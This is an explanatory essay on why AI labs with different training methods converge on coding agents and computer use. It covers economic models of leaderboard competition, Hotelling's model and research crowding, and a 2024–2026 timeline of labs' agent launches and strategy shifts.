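# Why AI labs with different research methods converge on coding and computer use

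## What it means for AI labs to converge

AI labs converge when they train their models in different ways but end up with models that can do the same things. A lab here means an organisation that trains large AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic presents itself as a safety research company, Google DeepMind grew out of work on game-playing systems and scientific problems, and OpenAI made its name with large language models. Despite these different backgrounds, their products are much alike. All three sell coding agents, which are models that write, run and correct software over many steps, and offer computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard.

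A coding agent might start with a complaint that a web shop charges sales tax twice. It searches the shop's code, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again. In computer use, the model receives a screenshot, responds with an action such as a click at a specific point, and then receives a new screenshot. This is slower than working in code, but it lets the model use programs that can only be operated through the screen, such as an old accounting package.

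The simplest explanation for the resemblance is that the labs train for the same tasks, and that the tasks shape a model more than the method does. Rival explanations are hard to compare without knowing how a lab trains a model and which kind of similarity they are meant to explain.

### How a lab trains a model

Training has two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and 0.05 gives a loss of about 3.0. Training repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce this loss across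 the whole body of text.

Liu points out in *Multi-Head Cross Entropy Loss* that cross-entropy loss ignores near misses. If the right token is "red", a model that predicts "green" incurs a large loss, and so does one that predicts "rabbit", even though "green" is the better guess. Liu asks whether the loss should account for this similarity. A lab that made this change would be using a different training method on the same tasks.

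Post-training covers the later stages, which shape what the model does well. A lab may train the model on examples of good answers, or on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. It may also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and the lab adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The tasks take place in RL environments, which are simulated workplaces with an automatic scorer. For coding, the environment might be a copy of the web shop's code together with tests that fail until the tax bug is fixed. If three of the model's sixteen attempts pass, the learning algorithm makes the steps in those three more likely and the steps in the other thirteen less likely. For computer use, the environment might be a replica of a shopping site, with a scorer that checks at the end whether the right order is in the site's database.

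A lab's research method and its target are partly independent. Labs with quite different learning algorithms can train models in the same environment, and one algorithm can run on environments for coding, law or chess. But the target does settle part of the method. Computer use requires a model that can read images of screens, and day-long projects require some way for the model to keep track of earlier work.

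### Five senses of convergence

In *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, Hubinger asked how similar AI systems would be during a takeoff, the period in which AI becomes far more powerful, and expected them to be very similar. One critic replied that systems can be alike in some ways and not in others. They could share algorithms but differ in the data that labs use to fine-tune them for particular jobs, so the critic argued that one should always say what they are "homogeneous in". Claims that labs converge should likewise specify what they converge on, and at least five things need separate names.

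Methods converge when labs use similar architectures, learning algorithms and training recipes. Targets converge when labs try to make their models good at the same tasks. Capability levels converge when the finished models are about equally good overall. Capability profiles converge when the models have the same strengths and weaknesses relative to their own overall level. Errors converge when models fail on the same test items more often than their accuracies alone would lead us to expect.

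Two models can have the same level but different profiles, or the reverse. Suppose Lab A's model scores 80 on coding, 60 on computer use and 40 on legal drafting, while Lab B's scores 40, 60 and 80. Both average 60, so their levels are equal, but a software company would choose Lab A's model and a law firm would choose Lab B's. If Lab C's model scores 40, 30 and 20, its level is half that of Lab A's, but its profile is identical because the scores are in the same proportions.

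Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, express this distinction geometrically. They treat a model's abilities as a vector with one number for each category. The vector's direction is the profile and its length is the level. They compare two profiles by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when the vectors are parallel. Labs A and C in the example have a cosine of exactly 1. Labs A and B have reversed strengths, but their cosine is still about 0.86 because all the scores are positive. A high cosine is therefore weaker evidence of a common profile than it looks.

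Two models can get the same score whether or not they fail on the same tasks. The invented labs A and B both score 60 on computer use, so if the test has 100 tasks, each model fails 40. The models could fail on the same 40 tasks or have no failures in common. If their failures were unrelated, they would both fail on about 16 tasks (40% of 40%).

The five need not move together. Raman and colleagues report that the leading models have drawn closer in performance while developers keep category-specific advantages. They also construct an example in which two developers turn investment into ability in very different ways but reach almost the same profile. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) makes a stronger case for difference, arguing that large companies license models from all the top labs because the labs have diverged in what they do best, which makes their models complements. Its clearest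 example is Harvey, a firm that sells AI tools to lawyers. Harvey built its product on OpenAI's models alone, then added Anthropic's and Google's in 2025 after its own tests on legal tasks found that there was "no longer a single best model". Seven models beat its original system, three of them from labs other than OpenAI. Google's Gemini did best at drafting and OpenAI's o3 at pre-trial analysis.

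Harvey's result is direct evidence about profiles, though it comes from one firm's benchmark of models that are now old. The market figures in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* are less direct evidence. Anthropic's 54% share of about $4 billion in enterprise spending on AI-assisted software development is consistent with a real advantage in coding, but price, contracts and habit also affect what companies buy. In surveys of about 100 firms, the share of very large companies using three or more model families rose from 68% in May 2025 to 81% in January 2026. Companies might use several because the models differ, or because they want a backup in case one fails.

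### Decorrelated methods

Methods are decorrelated when their successes and failures are largely independent, so one lab's results do little to predict another's. By contrast, if two labs use the same method and it stops yielding gains at one of them, the other should expect trouble too.

Some people in online discussions of AI risk argue that it is lucky that the labs build AI in much the same way, with the same paradigm (deep learning), architecture (the transformer, with adjustments), dataset (the text of the internet), loss (cross-entropy) and application (a chatbot for the public). They see two benefits. Safety researchers have only one kind of system to study, and the dangers are correlated, so there are fewer separate chances of disaster. If each method has a 10% chance of being catastrophically dangerous, four labs that share a method run a 10% risk between them, while four labs with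 fully independent methods run a risk of about 34%, because all four methods have to be safe and the chance of that is 0.9 to the fourth power. The same arithmetic applies to good outcomes, so independent methods also give more chances of a breakthrough.

The argument also implies that closed research makes the labs' work less correlated, because they can no longer copy each other's published results. It further implies that the lab whose research least resembles the others' adds the most risk of its own, even if it is behind. On this account, that lab is DeepMind. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is given as an example of a danger that passed. Musk's announcement suggested a system for science and mathematics that might, for instance, prove the Riemann hypothesis. Such an unusual application would have led to an unusual design, but xAI then built much the same kind of model as everyone else.

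The list is out of date as a description of the labs. Public chatbots are no longer the only application that matters, and a list limited to internet text and cross-entropy omits reinforcement learning, where much of the difference between labs could now lie. The list also combines methods (paradigm, architecture and loss) with an input (the dataset) and a target (the application), which need to be kept separate. The claim about closed research is plausible for methods, but secrecy does less to keep labs different when they hire each other's staff or can study each other's products.

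The most useful idea in the argument comes from the xAI example, which suggests that a lab's goal can determine its method. If a lab with an unusual goal would have needed an unusual design, then labs with the same goal may drift towards similar designs. Similar products would then not show that method is unimportant, because the methods would have become similar too. But xAI never built the unusual system, so the example shows only what someone expected to happen and doesn't test the idea.

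### Four explanations of similar capabilities

The first explanation in this section was that the labs share targets. Several labs want models that can write software and operate computers, and each succeeds in training for those tasks with its preferred method. If this explanation is right, the labs' models should be most alike on the tasks the labs targeted and less alike on others.

The inputs that labs share include training data, environments from outside suppliers, and staff who carry know-how from one employer to the next. Some practitioners go further and believe that the dataset determines nearly everything about how a model behaves. In their view, a large enough model that trains for long enough will approximate its data, and the architecture and the optimizer (the procedure that updates the model) affect only how efficiently it gets there. They base this impression on experience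 with many models, and it would take controlled experiments to establish it. If they are right, two labs that share data could choose different targets and still produce models that are alike in most respects, including odd gaps in their abilities.

Labs imitate what they can see of their rivals. Hubinger expected competitors to copy whatever had already worked, because a failed training run costs so much that it is safer to repeat a known success. Similarly, rival air forces fly fighter aircraft of broadly similar design, perhaps because two radically different designs are seldom equally good and the worse one soon goes out of service. A lab can copy a rival's product idea, a published technique, or the behaviour of the rival's model. Labs copy behaviour through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and this can transfer much that the copying lab did not intend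 to copy.

The last explanation is that one underlying ability improves performance on every task. A model that gets better at reasoning, or at holding a long plan together, also gets better at coding, computer use and legal drafting. In the exchange over Hubinger's post, the critic argued that how well a system keeps to human intentions depends significantly on its fine-tuning, which will vary from job to job, so shared algorithms would not be enough to make systems alike in this respect. The critic still expected them to end up alike, but because people would work to make them so. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters only up to a point, because once a system is general enough to do all the tasks, further tuning just selects the right one. Hubinger's concern was safety, but the disagreement also applies to capabilities. If training on a task mostly brings out an ability the model already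 has, then a lab's choice of targets explains rather little. It is also uncertain whether such a common ability is a deep property of these models or a contingent result of what labs have chosen to train.

The table sets out what each explanation predicts when it acts alone.

| Explanation | Tasks no lab targeted | Profiles | Errors | When one lab changes its target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared targets | Scores differ between labs | Alike on targeted tasks, scattered elsewhere | Little extra overlap | Its strengths move to the new target |
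| Shared inputs | Alike wherever the inputs are the same | Alike, including odd weaknesses | High overlap, often with the same wrong answer | Little changes until its inputs change |
| Imitation | Alike if the lab distils a rival's model, otherwise not | The follower's profile approaches the leader's | The follower repeats the leader's errors if it distils | Rivals follow after a delay |
| One underlying ability | Scores rise along with targeted tasks | Alike, with small differences | Overlap on the hardest items, with varied wrong answers | Little changes, and most tasks keep improving |

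These explanations can act together, and one can produce another. If several labs want coding agents, suppliers have a reason to build coding environments and sell them to all those labs. The shared target then creates a shared input, and models trained in those environments may pick up the same blind spots. A lab may also choose its target by watching which of a rival's products sells. Training on code might also strengthen the underlying ability. If so, a lab that aimed only at software would improve at law too, and its results would look like those of a lab with no particular target.

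Similar scores on coding tests are consistent with all four rows, so they do not distinguish between them. Scores on untargeted tasks are more useful, because shared targets and a single underlying ability predict opposite results on those tasks. But untargeted tasks are hard to identify, because outsiders rarely have a full list of what a lab trained on, and a task that looks untargeted may have been in the training environments. A lab that publicly changes its target gives a better test, as long as its data, staff and computing budget stay the same.

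## When competition for the same tasks produces the same capabilities: the theory

Economic theory predicts that labs competing to be best at the same tasks will produce similar models, but only under certain conditions. Raman and colleagues address this most directly, with a game about competition on leaderboards, which are public rankings of models. Labs in the game can use different methods while competing for the same rewards, as the shared-targets explanation assumes.

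### The game

There are N labs and K capabilities, such as coding, mathematics and legal drafting. Each lab i divides its investment among K inputs, and its choices form a list xᵢ. A production function Fᵢ turns this investment into a capability vector, θᵢ = Fᵢ(xᵢ). The lab's research method enters here, because two labs with different methods can get different capabilities from the same spending. The lab's payoff is its weighted win rate against its rivals minus its costs:

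uᵢ = [1/(N − 1)] Σⱼ Σₖ wₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − c(sᵢ)

Here j runs over lab i's N − 1 rivals and k over the capabilities, and θᵢₖ is lab i's ability in capability k. The weight wₖ is the importance of capability k, and the weights add up to 1. The function σ converts a lead into the probability of winning a head-to-head comparison. Its usual form is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 0.5 when two labs are level and approaches 1 as the lead grows. Lab i's total investment is sᵢ, and c(sᵢ) is its cost.

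Suppose coding has a weight of 0.7 and law 0.3, and a lab leads its only rival by 1 in coding and is level with it in law. It wins 73% of the coding comparisons and half of the legal ones, so its weighted win rate is about 66%. A small gain in ability raises the win rate on a task most when the labs are level on it, because σ is steepest there. Its slope is 0.25 at a tie and about 0.05 at a gap of 3, whether the lab is ahead or behind.

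The labs are in equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium, in game theory) when none of them can raise its payoff by changing only its own investment. At that point, the cosine between two labs' profiles is

cos(θᵢ, θⱼ) = (θᵢ · θⱼ) / (‖θᵢ‖ ‖θⱼ‖)

where the top line multiplies the two vectors capability by capability and adds up the results, and ‖θᵢ‖ is the length of lab i's vector.

### Similar methods, similar profiles

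The simplest result, Lemma 1, is that if two labs have the same production function, the game has an equilibrium in which they invest identically and their cosine is 1. If both labs make the same choice, they face the same rivals with the same technology, so whatever is best for one is best for the other. The lemma doesn't rule out other equilibria in which identical labs choose differently.

Real labs are never identical, so Theorem 2 relaxes the condition. Suppose that, for any given investment, the two labs' capabilities differ by at most ε, and that the rates at which extra investment raises each capability also differ by at most ε. There is then an equilibrium with

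cos(θᵢ, θⱼ) ≥ 1 − constant × (ε/m)² × (1 + L/μ)²

In this bound, m is a minimum length for the two capability vectors and L is a ceiling on how fast investment can raise capabilities. The number μ measures stability, and is large when a lab's investment depends mostly on its own returns and small when it depends heavily on what rivals do. Because ε is squared, making the labs ten times more alike shrinks the possible shortfall from 1 by a factor of a hundred. But if μ is close to zero, the bound guarantees nothing useful, since a slight difference in method could lead two labs to very different investments.

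Two labs whose methods have given similar results so far may still not meet the condition on rates, because another billion dollars could improve one method's results more than the other's.

### When cost differences keep labs apart

Theorem 3 covers the opposite case. Let Cᵢ(θ) be the least that lab i must spend to reach capability vector θ. Its marginal costs are the prices of one more unit of coding, one more unit of law, and so on. If two labs' marginal costs differ by at least δ throughout the relevant range, then in any equilibrium

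‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖ ≥ δ / [G(1 + ρ)]

G is an upper bound on how quickly a lab's marginal cost, net of its marginal reward, changes with its capabilities. ρ reflects how the two labs affect each other's incentives, and it shrinks as the number of labs grows.

A lab improves each capability until one more unit costs as much as the extra wins are worth. If two labs had exactly the same capabilities, they would face the same rewards but different costs, so at least one would want to change its capabilities. This holds only if the cost differences last. If a lab can buy or copy what makes its rival's coding work cheaper, δ falls towards zero and the guarantee that the labs will differ disappears.

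Distance alone doesn't prove that profiles differ, because one vector may simply be longer than the other. If d is the guaranteed distance and the vectors have lengths rᵢ and rⱼ, then

cos(θᵢ, θⱼ) ≤ 1 − [d² − (rᵢ − rⱼ)²] / (2rᵢrⱼ)

whenever the term in square brackets is positive. With two vectors of length 1 and a distance of 0.5, the cosine can't exceed 0.875. With lengths of 1 and 1.5, the difference in length could account for the whole distance, and the two profiles might be identical.

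In their Example 1, Raman and colleagues go further and construct a case of complete specialisation. There are two labs and two equally weighted capabilities, which could be coding and law. Lab 1 gets ln(1 + x) units of coding from investing x in it, but only a quarter as many units of law from the same investment. Lab 2 has the reverse advantage. Each unit of investment costs 1/18. In equilibrium, Lab 1 invests one unit in coding and nothing in law, and Lab 2 does the opposite.

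To see why neither lab wants to change, take Lab 1. Its coding ability is ln 2, about 0.69, against zero for Lab 2, so it wins two thirds of the coding comparisons. The slope of σ at that lead is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. Having already invested one unit, Lab 1 gets coding ability from further investment at a rate of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Its marginal return in coding is the product of the weight, the slope and this rate:

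1/2 × 2/9 × 1/2 = 1/18

This equals the marginal cost, so Lab 1 has no reason to invest more or less in coding. In law it trails by as much as it leads in coding, so the slope is again 2/9, and its first investment would yield ability at a rate of 1/4. The marginal return there is

1/2 × 2/9 × 1/4 = 1/36

which is only half the cost. The same calculation holds for Lab 2 with the capabilities reversed. The capability vectors are (0.69, 0) and (0, 0.69), and their cosine is zero.

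Lab 1's investment in coding has already halved the return on the next unit, so a modest advantage in coding wouldn't have kept it specialised. If its method were three quarters as productive in law as in coding, its first spending on law would return 1/12, more than the 1/18 it costs, and Lab 1 would start to diversify. In this example, a lab stays specialised only if it is at most half as productive in its weaker field.

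### Different methods with one profile

Example 2 shows that labs with different methods can have the same profile, which Theorem 2 might seem to rule out. Two labs again compete over two capabilities, but now each input contributes to both. An investment of x in an input adds its yield times ln(1 + x) to each capability.

| Lab and input | Yield in capability 1 (weight 0.35) | Yield in capability 2 (weight 0.65) | Equilibrium investment |
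|---|---|---|---|
| Lab 1, input 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Lab 1, input 2 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.545 |
| Lab 2, input 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.518 |
| Lab 2, input 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0 |

Lab 1 puts everything into input 2 and Lab 2 puts everything into input 1, but their capability vectors are about (0.022, 0.326) and (0.021, 0.292), with a cosine similarity of about 0.99999. If input 1 were expert-written worked examples and input 2 were reinforcement learning, the labs would have used different methods to become good at capability 2, and both would have neglected capability 1.

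The example shows labs reaching the same profile by different methods only if the inputs are real and distinct, as worked examples and reinforcement learning are. If the inputs are only labels, the example is closer to two similar labs behaving similarly, because swapping the names of Lab 2's inputs changes nothing in the game. After the swap, Lab 2's first input would yield 0.60 and 0.15, and its second 0.05 and 0.70, which is quite close to Lab 1's production function row by row.

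Much of the convergence also comes from the weights, which favor capability 2 for both labs. With equal weights and everything else unchanged, the equilibrium cosine falls to about 0.89, and the difference in the labs' methods shows more clearly in their capabilities. Lab 1's second capability is then nearly six times its first, while Lab 2's is only about 1.3 times its first.

Proposition 1 gives the exact requirement for a common profile. At that profile, every input each lab uses must have a marginal return equal to its marginal cost, and no unused input may have a marginal return above its marginal cost. Labs may meet this requirement with different inputs and production functions. In Example 2, Lab 1's marginal return is about 0.082 on the input it uses and 0.060 on the other. For Lab 2 the figures are about 0.078 and 0.077, so a rise of roughly 1% in the return on its unused input would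 lead it to invest in capability 1 as well. Labs with different methods can therefore have the same profile, but a small change in rewards may make their profiles diverge. Raman and colleagues describe the proposition as a restatement of the equilibrium conditions, and using it to predict convergence requires knowing each lab's returns, which outsiders rarely do.

### When laggards catch up

In the model so far, each lab invests once. Raman and colleagues also let labs invest over multiple periods, with capabilities that depend on everything a lab has invested to date. A lab's gap in a capability is how far it trails the leader in that capability.

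Under Proposition 2, all gaps shrink to zero if two conditions hold. The first is that returns to further investment fall to zero as total investment grows, so every lab's improvements eventually become tiny. The second is that labs improve where they are behind, by an amount at least proportional to the gap. If each improvement is at least half the lab's gap, for instance, then the gap is at most twice the improvement, so it must shrink to zero as the improvements do.

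Proposition 3 gives conditions under which labs would improve where they are behind. The main condition is that a lab with a large gap can still make easy progress. Every input must raise the lagging capability at a rate of at least √(μ × gap), where μ is a positive constant, different from the earlier one. Catching up is faster when μ is large, when the lagging capability has substantial weight in the contest, and when the cost of extra investment rises slowly.

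The condition covers every input because a lab's total investment is easier to predict than how it divides the money. It excludes Example 1, where spending on coding adds nothing to law, so a lab can't catch up in law by accident through its coding work. The argument that labs catch up is strongest where training in one field helps in others, which is also where the explanation based on one underlying ability is strongest.

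Raman and colleagues present these results as being about performance levels, but if every lab's gap in every capability disappears, the labs also end up with the same capability profile. In their leaderboard data, levels have drawn closer together while some differences in profile persist. Under this theory, that pattern is either a stage on the way to full convergence or a sign that the theory's conditions don't hold. The theory also assumes that each lab maximises only its payoff for the current period. A lab that planned several years ahead might leave a gap open in a field it expected to lose value.

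### How far the assumptions hold

Raman and colleagues use a win rate to stand for performance relative to rivals, and don't claim that labs literally maximise it. With this measure a small lead earns a small reward, whereas in many markets a small lead wins most of the customers. Their appendix shows what happens as σ gets closer to a step, so that the better model nearly always wins. Suppose ability equals spending, each unit costs α, and the slope of σ at a tie exceeds α. Two level labs will both want to spend slightly more. If one lab is ahead and the other has spent nothing, the second gains by spending twice as much as the leader. No stable pair of investments exists, so the theorems about equilibrium profiles don't apply. Labs in such a market might keep overtaking each other.

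The assumptions that every lab faces the same weights and that no lab can change them both favour convergence. A lab serving mostly programmers and a lab serving mostly lawyers would have different weights, so their capability profiles could differ even if their production functions were identical. A lab can also create a new market, which raises the weight on whatever its model does best. Evaluators have some influence on the weights too, as Raman and colleagues point out, because a leaderboard that gives a capability more weight makes it more valuable to improve.

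A stable equilibrium and catching up both require diminishing returns. A coding agent that speeds up its maker's research could counteract them, since each improvement would make the next one easier. The leader could then extend its lead, and rivals would end up at a lower level of capability even if they had chosen the same targets.

The game also has no buyers who want variety, so a lab's reward for winning a coding comparison doesn't depend on whether its model is a copy of the rival's or a real alternative. Raman and colleagues cite work by Donahue and Raghavan in which the usual win rate encourages sameness and differently weighted win rates encourage specialisation, so the choice of objective may largely determine the result. The game has no prices either, and economists have argued for almost a century about what happens when prices are included.

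### Two shops on a street

Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, complained of "an undue tendency for competitors to imitate each other" in quality, location and other respects. In his example, customers are spread evenly along a street with two shops that sell the same product. Each customer buys one unit and pays the shop's price plus a cost of 1 per unit of distance to carry it home. The street is 35 units long, with one shop 4 units from the left end and the other 1 unit from the right end. At equilibrium, the left shop charges 36, sells 18 units and earns 648, while the right shop charges 34, sells 17 and earns 578.

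Suppose the left shop moves 3 units towards its rival. Hotelling's formulas now give it a price of 37, sales of 18.5 and a profit of 684.5. It keeps the customers behind it, who have nowhere better to go, and wins some of those between the two shops. Similarly, a lab might move its profile towards a rival's, confident of keeping the users it already serves best.

Customers don't benefit when competing shops converge on the same location. Conversable Economist's *The Excessive Sameness of Politics and Hotelling's Main Street* (2014) describes a street numbered from 1 to 100, on which two shops leapfrog each other until they stand side by side in the middle. If the shops were at 25 and 75, no customer would be more than 25 numbers from one, but with both in the middle, customers at the ends have to travel about 50.

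*On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) concluded that Hotelling's argument for sellers minimising their differences is invalid. When the shops are too close together, no pair of prices is stable. If both shops stood in the middle of the 35-unit street and charged 35, each would sell 17.5 units and earn 612.5. Either could cut its price to 34, take every customer and earn 1,190. The other would respond with a lower price, and the profit that had attracted them to the middle would disappear. Shops that expect this have a reason to locate farther apart.

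Labs with interchangeable models can undercut each other in the same way, which gives them a reason to differ. That reason is absent from the game of Raman and colleagues, which is closer to an election. Miller quotes Hotelling's remark that competition between the Republican and Democratic parties does not produce two strongly contrasted positions. Voters pay no price, so parties that are alike don't risk a price war. Leaderboard votes are also free, so a lab that competes for rank has less reason to differ than one that competes for paying customers.

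The street also differs from AI because a shop that moves closer to one customer moves away from another, while a model can improve at coding and law together. Labs face a trade-off only to the extent that spending money, computing power or training time on one capability leaves less for the others.

### Crowding into the best problems

Unlike Hotelling's model, in which sellers choose what to offer, *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) models researchers choosing what to work on. It finds that competition draws too many researchers to the most rewarding problems, even when inventors receive the full social value of what they invent. This happens because someone who joins a popular problem gets an equal chance at the reward, partly by reducing the chances of the people already working on it.

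The simplest example has two researchers and two problems, worth 3 and 1. A researcher working alone on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it. Two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance, which is less than double because they partly duplicate each other's work. If there is only one period, the expected value to society is 1.5 whether both work on the more valuable problem (1/2 × 3) or each works on a different one (3/8 × (3 + 1)).

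If the researchers have a second period to work on whatever remains unsolved, splitting up in the first period gives a higher expected total, about 2.55 compared with 2.5 when both start on the valuable problem, because they can still solve the valuable problem later. But a researcher whose colleague has already chosen the valuable problem expects 1.25 from joining in and only about 0.90 from taking the other one, so both work on the valuable problem.

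The loss here is small, but it can grow with many problems. In the standard version of Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, researchers discover solutions independently and can't move to a new problem afterwards. The number working on a problem then rises linearly with its value, above a minimum, whereas the ideal number rises only with the square root. By their rough calculation, the ideal allocation yields up to about 20% more total value than the competitive one. They find larger losses when researchers can move to new problems, because one researcher's success forces everyone else on the problem to spend resources on switching. The bias disappears in the version without movement if a given percentage increase in researchers always raises the chance of discovery by the same percentage.

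A problem can be "hot" in this model because it is valuable, easy or cheap to work on. Bryan and Lemus reach a related conclusion in an abstract that Marginal Revolution (2017) reprinted. In their model, firms "race toward easy projects" and don't capture the full value of their inventions, and both effects distort the direction of research. If a skill were both valuable and unusually easy to train, we would expect many labs to work on it under these theories.

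This theory addresses why competitors choose the same targets, but not whether they end up with the same capabilities. It also fits AI imperfectly. In the basic model, whoever solves a problem first takes the whole prize, and the problem is no longer available to others. But a lab that builds the second good coding agent can still sell it. Labs therefore lose less by joining a crowded area, which might make crowding worse. Differences among researchers reduce crowding, because people with unusual skills or beliefs may choose areas that others neglect.

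### Whether competition rewards specialisation

Ilya Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI before he started the research company SSI, expects competition to make AI companies specialize in different areas. In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that "competition loves specialization" and that this happens in both markets and evolution. He was describing a future in which AI systems learn on the job, as people do. One company's system might then be far better than the others in some complicated area of the economy, while another company's might be the best at litigation.

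Patel objected that specialisation seemed to contradict the premise, because a system able to learn like a person could learn any of these jobs. Sutskever answered that expertise accumulates. A company would have used a great deal of computing power and experience to become excellent in one field, and its rivals wouldn't want to learn the same things from the beginning.

In the game's terms, Sutskever is claiming that experience creates lasting differences in marginal cost, which is the condition of Theorem 3. Diminishing returns have the opposite effect, because the specialist has already made the easy progress in its field, while a newcomer still has that progress to make and can perhaps learn from what the specialist sells. Which effect is stronger depends on the field. Experience that rivals can't obtain, such as years of confidential legal files, would favour specialisation, while skills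 that any lab can train by buying or building the same tasks would favour catching up.

Patel then objected that specialisation would require several companies to reach the human-like learner at about the same time, because the first to get there could assign a copy to every job in the economy. Sutskever called this a valid argument, but said he had a strong intuition that things would not go that way. He gave no reason beyond the general gap between theory and practice. In the game, a lab invests in another field only if the extra wins are worth more than the investment. If Patel is right, cheap copies of a single learner would make almost every field worth entering for the company that had it, and the result could be one dominant lab instead of several specialists or several equals.

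Elsewhere in the interview, Sutskever made a more general version of his claim: if several AI agents work on one problem and can see each other's work, an agent that sees others taking an approach will look for a different one. The researchers in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model also respond to crowding, since each newcomer to a problem lowers its expected reward and eventually makes a neglected problem more attractive, but they don't spread out enough. Competitors can therefore try to differ and still crowd together a good deal, and Sutskever's point doesn't establish how far apart they will end up.

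Sutskever also thinks the companies' technical approaches will probably converge eventually. He forecasts that labs will come to use similar methods and still be good at different things, which is roughly the reverse of the pattern that shared targets would explain.

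## What the labs chose to build, and why coding and computer use

So far, the large AI companies have not specialised in the way Sutskever expects. Since October 2024, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, xAI and Meta have all released coding agents, and at least five of the six have offered some form of computer use. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Google changed course to catch up with Anthropic in coding.

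These decisions are evidence of the labs' targets. The best evidence comes from decisions that required a company to give something up, such as closing a video app to free computing power or taking a senior researcher off other work to run a coding team. They are stronger evidence than a statement that coding is a priority, which any company can make.

### The order of the launches

Anthropic released a public test version of computer use on 22 October 2024. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reports results on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of the tasks from screenshots alone and 22.0% when it could take more steps. The next-best system completed 7.8% from screenshots. Anthropic warned that the feature was "at times cumbersome and error-prone". The company said it already led the field in coding,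 so it was building on a strength there, but it released computer use while the model still failed most of the test.

Google followed in December. *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (Hassabis, 2024) announced a new model and two prototypes. Project Mariner operates a web browser, and Jules takes a problem in a code repository, plans a fix and carries it out. In the same announcement, Google's chief executive, Pichai, wrote that the company had spent the past year investing in "more agentic models", meaning models that can plan several steps ahead and act under supervision.

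OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own browser, on 23 January 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing Operator*, 2025). Amazon released its browser agent, Nova Act, on 31 March (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon introduces Nova Act*, 2025).

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, appeared on 24 February 2025 (Willison, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, 2025). OpenAI's Codex CLI, which runs in a programmer's command window, followed on 16 April (Kahn, *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*, 2025). *Meet Kiro!* (Spittel, 2025) announced Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, on 14 July. xAI had no coding agent until Grok Build in May 2026 (Bloomberg, *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic*, 2026).

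| Company | Computer use | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Computer use test version, 22 October 2024 | Claude Code, 24 February 2025 |
| Google | Project Mariner (prototype), December 2024 | Jules (prototype), December 2024 |
| OpenAI | Operator, 23 January 2025 | Codex CLI, 16 April 2025 |
| Amazon | Nova Act, 31 March 2025 | Kiro, 14 July 2025 |
| xAI | Not established | Grok Build, 14 May 2026 |
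| Meta | Computer-use guide for the Muse Spark model, 2026 | Muse Code, summer 2026 |

Which coding agent counts as a company's first depends on the definition. OpenAI had a code-generating tool called Codex in 2021, and in early 2023 it added a feature to ChatGPT that could run the code it wrote. Willison (2025), in *2025*, describes that feature as his first encounter with the coding-agent pattern. Amazon already sold a programming assistant called Q. The table covers products that companies presented as agents for software work.

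The early launches were too close together for copying finished products to explain much. Anthropic's test version and Google's prototypes came only seven weeks apart, and the year of investment that Pichai described began before Anthropic had released anything of the kind. Several companies probably chose the same targets independently, perhaps because they saw the same opportunities. But Meta and xAI released their coding agents more than a year after Claude Code, when they could see what was selling.

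### OpenAI cuts its side projects

In March 2026, OpenAI decided to concentrate on coding tools and business customers. The Wall Street Journal reported the change on 16 March, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, had told a company-wide meeting that "we cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests". The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy to focus on coding tools* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Mark Chen, the head of research, were deciding which projects to scale back.

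The labs had many possible products to choose from. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* lists a web browser, shopping tools, a health service, consumer devices, an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and a social feed for videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI did not drop all of these. Altman seemed to confirm that it would still make devices, and adult mode was still going ahead when the article was published.

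In March OpenAI planned to move video generation into ChatGPT, but it then closed Sora, reportedly to free computing power for training and running other models. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* gives this motive in one sentence, without naming a source. If it is right, Sora's closure is a direct example of a lab moving resources from one target to another.

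OpenAI meanwhile put more effort into selling to businesses. It formed partnerships with consulting and private equity firms to spread Frontier, its platform for business agents, and placed engineers with consulting firms and corporate partners. Quartz reports that, according to Simo, Codex has more than two million weekly users, roughly four times as many as in January. So when OpenAI changed its strategy, it was backing a product that was already growing quickly.

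Anthropic's success influenced the decision. Simo called it a "wake-up call", and the Journal described it as the immediate trigger. Anthropic had released far fewer kinds of product than OpenAI, and businesses had adopted Claude Code and Cowork, another of its agent products. OpenAI also had its own reasons. Sora's app had reached first place in Apple's App Store and then stopped growing, and employees said computing power moved between teams at short notice. Both companies were also preparing to go public, and a Gartner analyst told Tech Brew that business customers bring "larger, and predictable revenue".

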